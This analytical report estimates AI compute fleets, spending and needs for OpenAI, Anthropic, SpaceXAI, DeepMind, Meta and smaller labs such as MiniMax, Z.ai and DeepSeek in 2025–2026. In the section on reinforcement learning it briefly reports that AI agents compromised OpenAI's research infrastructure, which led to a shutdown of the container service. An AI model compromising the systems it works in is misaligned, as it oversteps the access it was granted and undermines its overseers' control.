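A lag of two quarters cuts the world's working compute to about 12 million H100e. In Epoch AI's model, that lag also means that only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were in use, which reduces DeepMind's compute to about 1.26 million H100e and the Meta lab's to about 0.84 million. The five developers would then have 5.7 million, or 47% of the world's working compute. OpenAI's estimate would fall a little as well. The five developers' share would be 51% if the longer lag were applied only to the world total, leaving their compute at 6.1 million.

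So the five probably used less than half of the total under either assumption, although a two-quarter lag puts their share close to half. Their share could have been above half if the lag was longer than that or if several of the estimates are too low.

The share for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI is easier to estimate, because it doesn't require a guess about how Google and Meta divide their chips. The three together had about 3.6 million H100e, which is 22% of the world's working compute assuming a one-quarter lag, or 30% assuming a two-quarter lag.

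Smaller labs train their own models on the world's remaining AI chips, and some companies use them to run models that anyone can download. Others use them for work on images, biology or robotics. Recommender systems take up a large part of the capacity at the biggest internet companies. Epoch AI has not attempted a full breakdown of these uses.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably rising. The five developers' compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to quadruple their compute again during the year, and the world's total to triple. If that happens, the two companies' combined share will grow from about 18% to 24% by the end of 2026, assuming a one-quarter lag.

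### OpenAI's memo to investors

OpenAI sent the memo behind Anthropic's estimate to investors in April 2026 under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo also contained forecasts, and some of its figures deserve more trust than others.

| Subject of the claim | Capacity in the memo | Kind of figure |
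| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Company's own figure, also published |
| OpenAI, 2030 | 30 GW | Company's plan |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | Rival's estimate |
| Anthropic, end of 2026 | 3–4 GW | Rival's forecast |
| Anthropic, end of 2027 | 7–8 GW | Rival's forecast |

OpenAI wanted to persuade investors that it had a lasting advantage when both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. It argued that Anthropic had been too cautious about buying compute and would run short. When reporters asked Anthropic about the memo, it pointed to a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027, according to Quartz. That agreement is not evidence of how much capacity Anthropic had in 2025.

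OpenAI was far from securing the 30 gigawatts it was targeting. It told investors that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts, and a source told taekim that the company could see where another 14 would come from. That left about 8 gigawatts with no identified source.

The memo also made a nearer-term forecast that OpenAI would reach a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts. Quartz took this to mean within a year, and Epoch AI took it to mean during 2027. Epoch AI's reading is more plausible, since the shorter deadline would require OpenAI to expand its 2025 capacity at least fivefold by early 2027. Even reaching 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 would require its capacity to grow 2.5-fold two years in a row.

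### Late 2026

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's computing power will more than triple, to over 5 million H100e, because newer chips do more work per dollar. But rental prices for compute rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's older long-term contracts may protect it from some of that increase, but any money it spent at the new prices would have bought less computing power than Epoch AI assumes.

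OpenAI's longer-term plans have grown since the memo. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays a Financial Times report on a private July presentation in which OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February, it had given investors a target of about $600 billion. Stan cautions that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending, so the real increase could be smaller.

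OpenAI has also signed for capacity that it can't use yet, which doesn't belong in an estimate of its current fleet. A single leased site has more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November, the cloud provider TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

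Anthropic's accounts are the best recent evidence of how much compute it has. Forlini reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports $9.9 billion for the third. About $5 billion of the third-quarter spending was for short-term capacity, which is more expensive, so an estimate of Anthropic's compute should price that capacity separately from the rest.

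The short-term part comes to $20 billion a year, which would rent about 500,000 H100e at $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly what Google agreed to pay SpaceX. The remaining $4.9 billion for the quarter comes to about $19.5 billion a year. That would rent 1.5 million H100e at $1.50 an hour, or about 2 million at $1.13, the price implied by Anthropic's late-2025 spending and Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet. Anthropic therefore had an average of roughly 2 to 2.5 million H100e during the third quarter. Applying $1.50 to the whole bill would have given 3 million.

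This calculation is rough, but the known additions support it. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana grew by 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding these 480,000 H100e to the end-2025 estimate gives about 1.7 million, not counting Colossus 2 or any new capacity from Google, Microsoft and other suppliers.

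A fleet of 2 to 2.5 million H100e would need roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts, so OpenAI's forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 looks reasonable. Other forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would require Anthropic to about double its capacity in the last few months of the year.

The OpenAI memo's forecast of 7 to 8 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2027 may be too low. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom, on a conference call in September, indicated demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. If the 5 gigawatts are all new capacity, adding them to the 3 or 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 would bring Anthropic to 8 or 9. If they are a running total, Anthropic would need another 2 to 3 gigawatts from its other suppliers to match the memo's forecast. However, demand for chips in 2027 is only a forecast of working capacity,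 and chips that Broadcom delivers late in the year may not run until 2028.

Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 80% more than a year of compute would cost at its third-quarter rate.

Some of Anthropic's growth in compute reduces what SpaceXAI has left. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e. After Anthropic took over Colossus 1, around 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic was also using part of Colossus 2. Google is due to begin renting about 280,000 H100e in October, which would reduce SpaceXAI's total further. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. At Google's price, that would rent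 about 940,000 H100e.

Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. If Anthropic's capacity is all in place by then, SpaceXAI would have a little over 0.8 million left, not much more than at the end of 2025. Counting everything SpaceX owns as SpaceXAI's would then overestimate SpaceXAI's compute by a factor of about two and a half.

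There are no comparable figures for DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs for late 2026. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to serve Google Cloud in 2026, about the same share as in 2025, so DeepMind's compute has probably grown roughly in line with Google's fleet. Meta's cloud contracts were due to supply more capacity in 2026, but Meta may also begin renting out some of its own chips.

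## What a frontier developer needs its compute for

A frontier developer uses its chips for experiments, final training runs, reinforcement learning, serving customers, and running the AI agents that now do part of its research. Estimating each use separately gives a total to compare with the fleet estimates, and shows how that total would change if, for example, the number of customers doubled. Developers rarely publish the figures needed for these estimates, so the examples below use invented but plausible ones. The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI then provide a check on the overall picture.

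### Final training runs

> Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Parameter* is another word for a weight, and a token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the model does two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per weight. The formula uses *active* parameters because many current models use only some of their weights for any one token. An analyst who uses the full parameter count may overestimate the work several times over.

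> Chips needed = operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Here is one run, with every input assumed:

| Assumption | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 trillion |
| Length of the run | 90 days |
| Utilisation | 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak |

The run takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One H100 at 20% utilisation does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the developer needs about 39,000 H100e. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, the run costs about $126 million.

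Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong. Developers often train in 16-bit arithmetic and quote utilisation against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half its 8-bit peak. A quoted 40% is then equivalent to 20% of the 8-bit peak used here. Combining the 40% with the 8-bit speed would halve the estimate.

As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same utilisation and over the same 90 days, that would need about 162,000 H100e, or roughly 60% of Colossus 1. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would need about 810,000 H100e for 90 days, a third or more of what Anthropic probably had in the third quarter of 2026.

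The developer could also run the same job for 180 days on half the chips and release the model three months later. So the number of chips a training run needs depends partly on how soon the developer wants the model.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

There is no formula for how much compute experiments need, because researchers always have more ideas than chips to test them on, and they usually learn more from larger trials. Outsiders can only estimate it by subtracting the compute used for final training runs and reinforcement learning from total research compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that the remainder is large.

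In reinforcement learning, the model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, and about six for each token it learns from. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and learns from all of them. Generating them takes a third as many operations as learning from them, but it may still need more chips because generation uses a smaller share of each chip's arithmetic capacity. At 5% utilisation, generation would occupy about 5,200 H100e for 90 days, while learning at 20% would occupy about 3,900. If the developer discards half of the answers before the model learns from them, learning needs less compute, but generation needs the same amount.

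A model that is learning to use software also needs isolated environments to practise in, called containers, which run mostly on ordinary processors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how AI agents were changing the company's research, says that OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training in July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. An estimate based on accelerators alone would miss this kind of bottleneck.

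### Serving customers

> Inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Suppose customers of the same model send and receive 10 trillion tokens a day, traffic in the busiest hour is twice the daily average, and the chips reach 20% utilisation in that hour. The average is 116 million tokens a second and the peak is 231 million. At 400 billion operations per token, the peak load is 9.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the developer needs about 234,000 H100e.

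That is six times as many chips as the training run used, and serving continues past 90 days. Thirty days of serving takes as many operations as the whole training run.

The inference formula is less reliable than the training formula because it assumes that every token takes the same amount of compute. Sacra lists prices for three Claude models, and all three cost five times as much per token written as per token read. Prices don't necessarily match the developer's costs, but there is a technical reason for a gap. A model can read a long prompt in one pass, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step. Serving many customers at once shares each fetch among them, but the chip's arithmetic units still spend much of their time waiting. If utilisation in the busiest hour were 5% instead of 20%, the example would need about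 936,000 H100e.

Long prompts also add work that the formula leaves out, because the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Caching saves work by storing the results for text that customers send repeatedly, and Anthropic charges less for such text. "Reasoning" models write long working notes before they answer, and an outsider who counts only the visible answers will miss most of those tokens. Because of these unknowns, an inference estimate based only on a guessed token count could easily be wrong by a factor of four or five in either direction.

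### AI agents that do the developer's research

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI also found that the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time before June. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

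OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put median use in October at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

These sums are probably a small part of OpenAI's compute spending, though they are large per person. Suppose that OpenAI has 2,000 researchers who each use an average of $5,000 a day on 250 days a year. This assumes that the average is about twice the median, because a few people use far more than the rest. Their use would come to $2.5 billion a year at list prices. If the computing costs OpenAI a third of the list price, the bill is about $830 million, or less than 2% of the $50 billion it expects to spend on compute in 2026. Two more fourfold increases would bring the bill to about $13 billion, so this estimate could be out of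 date within months.

The number of agents is a poor guide to the compute they use. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 2,800 tokens a second in total. About 11 H100e could run a model with 200 billion active parameters at that rate, even at 5% utilisation.

The larger effect of coding agents on compute demand may be indirect, because they make it easier to run experiments, which need chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to greater use of its coding agents, but notes that its researchers also had much more compute than in 2025. More compute would lead to more experiments even without agents, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase the agents caused.

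Agents could also reduce the need for chips by writing software that serves models more efficiently, but they are not yet good at this. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended version added that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company that believes this has a reason to buy more research compute than its current staff could use.

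### The split between research and serving

Press accounts of Anthropic's filing disagree about how the company divided its compute in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion figure can't be right, because the filing lists a total of $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for those six months. It is probably the whole research and development expense, including salaries.

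The $2.4 billion fits the total much better. It is 27% of $8.945 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise reports that less than a third of the total went to serving customers. That leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73%, most of which went to research. Some of that $6.5 billion may have paid for free users or for Claude's office work inside the company, so 73% is an upper estimate of the research share.

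At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $6.5 billion would pay for about 12 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Anthropic may have trained a model larger than Grok 4, but final training runs alone are unlikely to have used that much compute in six months. The rest must have gone to experiments, reinforcement learning and agents.

Kahn also reports that serving costs rose 135% in a year, which implies that they were about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of Anthropic's compute bill. So research has taken a growing share of the compute even though the number of customers has soared. Revenue rose about 14-fold over the same year, so an analyst who had scaled the 2025 serving cost with revenue would have overestimated the 2026 cost by a factor of six.

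OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, but about half of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. A larger share for serving makes sense, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion also exceeded its revenue, which capefearadvisors puts at $13.07 billion, based on accounts made public by the press.

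Anthropic was in the same position in 2025 but left it within months. The table combines quarterly revenue from Sacra with the compute figures in the filing. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the half-year total and Sacra's ratio for the second quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% |
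| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The share was 55% for the first half of 2026 as a whole, but it fell from 72% to 48% during that period, so it would be a mistake to treat 55% as normal and use it to predict compute from revenue.

Compute's share of revenue rose in the third quarter mostly because of the price of compute. A long contract in 2025 cost roughly a third of the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. If Anthropic had paid a third as much for its $5 billion of short-term capacity, its whole compute bill would have been about $6.5 billion, or 39% of revenue instead of 58%. Anthropic also cut its own prices, which it estimates reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next, but adding that back would lower the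 share only to 56%.

### Which uses can wait

Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so a developer has to own or rent enough chips for the busiest hour. It can move some of the load to quieter hours. Anthropic, for instance, discounts batch jobs, which are requests that don't need an immediate response. Most of the remaining load follows the customers' working day.

This leaves chips free at quiet times. In the serving example, the average load is half the peak, so 117,000 H100e are unused on average over a typical day, three times what the training run needs. But this spare capacity comes and goes within a day, and a large training run needs the same linked chips working together for weeks. Small experiments fit the gaps better, as does generating answers for reinforcement learning, which a developer can spread over many machines and stop at short notice. A developer that fills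 its quiet hours this way needs fewer chips than the sum of its peak serving load and its research load.

Research can also wait for longer periods, though this slows progress. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. On August 7, it further restricted work with its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85% of the decrease.

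Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had about a quarter of the GPUs in this group before the restrictions, and that the group's total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover one week and only reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a developer can put off a project without needing fewer chips, because its researchers quickly find something else to run. A regulator who restricts one kind of training is therefore unlikely to shrink the developer's orders much.

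### Why need depends on price and revenue

A developer can always find a use for more chips, so its "need" is the amount it is willing to pay for. For serving, the limit is what customers will pay. Kahn's figures imply that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Even at three times the price, the chips would have cost 45 cents per dollar of revenue, so renting expensive capacity was probably still better than turning customers away.

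Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo quotes the company as blaming this mainly on short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the quarter would have been profitable.

Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily reduce what developers spend. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that costs were falling quickly as chips and software improved, but that usage was growing faster. Lower prices make it worthwhile to give agents longer jobs, and jobs that nobody would have paid for before. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has been growing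 about threefold a year.

Research brings in no revenue until much later, if it ever does, so a developer's research budget depends on the revenue it expects and on how much investors will provide. In November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses, which would pay for roughly a year and a half of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

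Expected revenue can change a lot within one quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. A planner who expected the second-quarter growth to continue would have forecast about $28 billion of revenue for the third quarter and, with compute at 48% of revenue, a need for $13.6 billion of compute. Actual revenue was $17 billion, which would require only $8.2 billion of compute at the same ratio.

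## How much compute smaller labs need

An estimate of a smaller lab's compute needs has to start with what the lab is trying to make. A company that adapts someone else's model may need only a few dozen chips for a week or two. A lab that trains its own general-purpose model and wants it to be at most a year behind the best probably needs tens of thousands of chips year-round.

### What different labs need

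The best figures for labs that train general-purpose models come from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), because both published accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025 and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025.

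Denain and Wu assume an hour on an H800 cost $1.50 to $3.00. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same 8-bit speed but slower links between chips, so it counts as one H100e. At those prices, MiniMax's research used 5,000 to 11,000 H100e on average and Z.ai's used 8,000 to 16,000. Neither range includes chips that served customers, and Z.ai's also leaves out hardware the company owned or leased. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

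Fleets of that size are probably too small now. Suppose a lab wanted to match Grok 4 about a year after its release. If better methods have since cut the compute required to a third, a 90-day run would need 54,000 H100e instead of 162,000 and would cost about $175 million at $1.50 per H100e-hour. But final training runs made up only 23% of MiniMax's research compute and 12% of Z.ai's. At those shares, the lab's total research compute would cost $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. This estimate may be too high, because Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size (*Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026).

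Some smaller labs can now afford such a bill. Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) through its listing and a later share sale, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to the same article.

Mistral, a French developer, has chosen to own some of its chips. The Energy Mag's *Mistral AI Secures $830 Million Debt Deal for France AI Data Center* (2026) describes a 44-megawatt site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB200, so the site should provide about 35,000 H100e. The 44 megawatts come to nearly 3,200 watts per chip, about 50% more than an installed GB200 needs, so the figure probably includes cooling or leaves room for more chips.

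Specialised models can cost much less to train. Denain and Wu's median estimate for the final training run of Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, is $18 million, enough to rent about 4,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each. Their estimates range from $5 million to $51 million because MiniMax didn't publish enough detail to calculate the amount of computing precisely. Specialising can also make a model cheaper to serve. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, designed its 2025 model Command A to run on two GPUs.

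A lab that adapts an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, skips the part of training that takes the most compute. The memory it needs depends on how many weights it changes. Changing all of them usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also has to store the corrections and their running averages. A model with 1.6 trillion weights would need about 26 terabytes, the memory of 320 H100s, plus room for the training text. Freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones takes less memory. About 20 H100s could hold the frozen model at one byte per weight.

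A team led by Huawei used the expensive method on a DeepSeek model of that size. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team had a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, which are slower than H100s. Renting 1,000 H100s at $1.50 an hour each would cost $1.1 million a month.

Compute is hardest to estimate for labs that do research and serve few customers, since they have little revenue and publish few accounts. Their funding gives a rough limit. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. If it spent half of that on compute over two years, it could rent about 57,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour each. Half is a reasonable guess, since Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses puts research compute at 59% of the total, excluding the cost of serving customers. The same calculation gives about 38,000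 H100e each for Thinking Machines and Reflection, which both raised about $2 billion in 2025. Any later funding would raise these limits.

| Aim | Example | H100e | Cost of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model, 2025 | MiniMax, research only | 5,000–11,000 | $141 million a year |
| General model, 2025 | Z.ai, research only | 8,000–16,000 | $216 million a year |
| General model, 2026 | Matching Grok 4 with a third of the compute | 54,000 for 90 days | $175 million for the final run, $0.8–1.5 billion for all research |
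| Specialised model | Hailuo 02, final run | About 4,000 for 90 days | $5–51 million |
| Adapted open model | Huawei-led team | Under 1,000 | Up to $1.1 million a month |
| Research, few customers | Safe Superintelligence, from its funding | About 57,000 | $750 million a year |

### DeepSeek's $6 million training run

The best-known cost figure for a smaller lab's model is the $6 million that DeepSeek's parent company claimed (Fortune, 2026). It comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model.

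> 2,048 H800s × about 57 days ≈ 2.79 million chip-hours
>
> 2.79 million chip-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The main part of the run took 2.66 million chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at 17% of their peak 8-bit speed. If DeepSeek had hidden most of the hours, the implied speed would have been suspiciously high.

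But $5.6 million is only the rental value of the final run. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run's share of research compute was between OpenAI's 10% and MiniMax's 23%, the total compute cost was between $25 million and $58 million, including failed runs but not staff. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a team of 150 would cost $15 million to $30 million a year even if everyone were junior. Collecting and cleaning the training data would cost extra.

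The $2 an hour is also an assumed rental price, and a lab that buys its chips has to pay for them up front. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. The V3 run used about 4% of that number.

Labs also need chips to serve their models. DeepSeek reported that on one day in late February 2025, it used an average of 1,814 H800s, and 2,224 at the busiest time, to serve V3 and its reasoning model R1. At $2 per chip per hour, that cost about $87,000 a day, so 64 days of serving would cost as much as training V3. DeepSeek was already limiting the number of chips it used for serving. According to SemiAnalysis, it processed requests in very large batches, which made replies slower but left more chips for research.

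### Why following costs less than leading

A follower can skip some experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. Several labs built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little had been published about how to do so.

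If followers saved a lot on experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found mixed evidence. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo's experiments.

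Open weights save more compute, since a lab can start from a finished model. In September 2026, DeepSeek released the 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash under a licence that allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Other licences are stricter. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

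A lab can also train its model on answers written by a stronger model, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Generating that many tokens with R1 and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take roughly 1,400 H100e-hours, or about $2,000 at $1.50 an hour. This assumes 5% utilisation for generation and 20% for training. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

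That price covers only the last step, since someone had already paid to train both R1 and the smaller model. Distilled models can also do better on the benchmarks their makers targeted than on other tasks. Epoch AI's author guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces a follower's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Labs seem to find distillation worthwhile. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks could have yielded 100 billion tokens.

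A lab that aims for last year's best score can serve its customers with far less computing than the leader needed, because the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. The decline slowed from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year after two years. But these are prices for running models, so they don't show how quickly training costs fall. They also partly reflect competition, since the first company to reach a score can charge more until others catch up.

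Chinese developers combine several of these savings. Li (2026) writes in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models, which are smaller and use a small share of their weights for each token, may cost about a tenth as much to train as foreign rivals.

### Why compute still holds followers back

The main weakness in the argument that smaller labs can follow the leaders with less compute is that the leaders can use most of the same methods. They read smaller labs' papers, study their open models, and can hire their researchers. If a new method halves the compute needed for training, a lab with ten times as much compute as its rival keeps that advantage, because both can use the method. Epoch AI's essay concludes that distillation is the only one of these methods that clearly favours followers, and that it probably can't close a tenfold gap. In 2025,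 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Benchmark results are more favourable to followers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card have trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. But the head of Z.ai, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of distilled models, and the leaders may have stronger models that they haven't released.

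These findings are compatible if followers can stay a fixed distance behind the leaders but can't easily overtake them. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and better methods keep cutting the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, a lab that stays one year behind needs only a fifteenth of the leader's training compute, but its own runs still have to grow fivefold a year.

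Serving gets more expensive too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the newest frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of any fixed level of performance falls. A lab that copies the frontier's larger models and longer reasoning takes on part of that increase. In mid-2026, DeepSeek decided to charge twice as much at peak hours, which DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares to electricity pricing. The higher peak price suggests that even a lab known for efficient serving was short of chips at busy times.

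Open-weight developers can avoid some of this cost because other companies also serve their models. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, it at first handled 88% of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Within 20 days, its share fell to 22%, while total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. These figures come from an Epoch AI study, as reported by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

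DeepSeek can therefore put more than 70% of its compute into training, by the same study's estimate. An analyst who counted only DeepSeek's own chips would miss most of the hardware that runs its models. When other companies run those models, however, DeepSeek loses revenue that could have paid for research. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

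Chinese developers also have trouble buying chips even when they have the money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* attributes a fall in Tencent's capital spending in 2025 to difficulty getting AI chips, so that year's spending was a poor measure of its demand for chips. Supply improved in 2026 as Chinese factories made more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. Epoch AI found that job postings at six Chinese developers suggest they still rely on Nvidia, though they are exploring domestic chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

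### How small buyers get their chips

Most smaller labs rent their compute. MiniMax gets all its research compute from cloud providers. Z.ai gets most of its research compute from them too, though Rhodium Group reports that it also wants to build its own capacity. Some Chinese labs rent chips abroad.

Renting suits a lab that needs a large cluster for only a few months. But at $4.50 an hour, roughly what Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the 90-day run on 54,000 H100e would cost $525 million instead of $175 million. With a longer, cheaper contract, the lab keeps paying for the chips after the run ends, and a small lab may not have enough customers or experiments to keep them busy.

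Young labs can reduce their computing bills with credits, which are vouchers for computing time that cloud companies give to promising customers. An estimate based on a lab's cash spending will miss the chips it uses this way. Labs may also sell shares to a chip company and use the money to buy or rent that company's chips. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, led Reflection's $2 billion funding round in October 2025. When a lab spends an investor's money on the investor's chips, the investment and the chip order are partly the same money, so they are not independent signs of demand.

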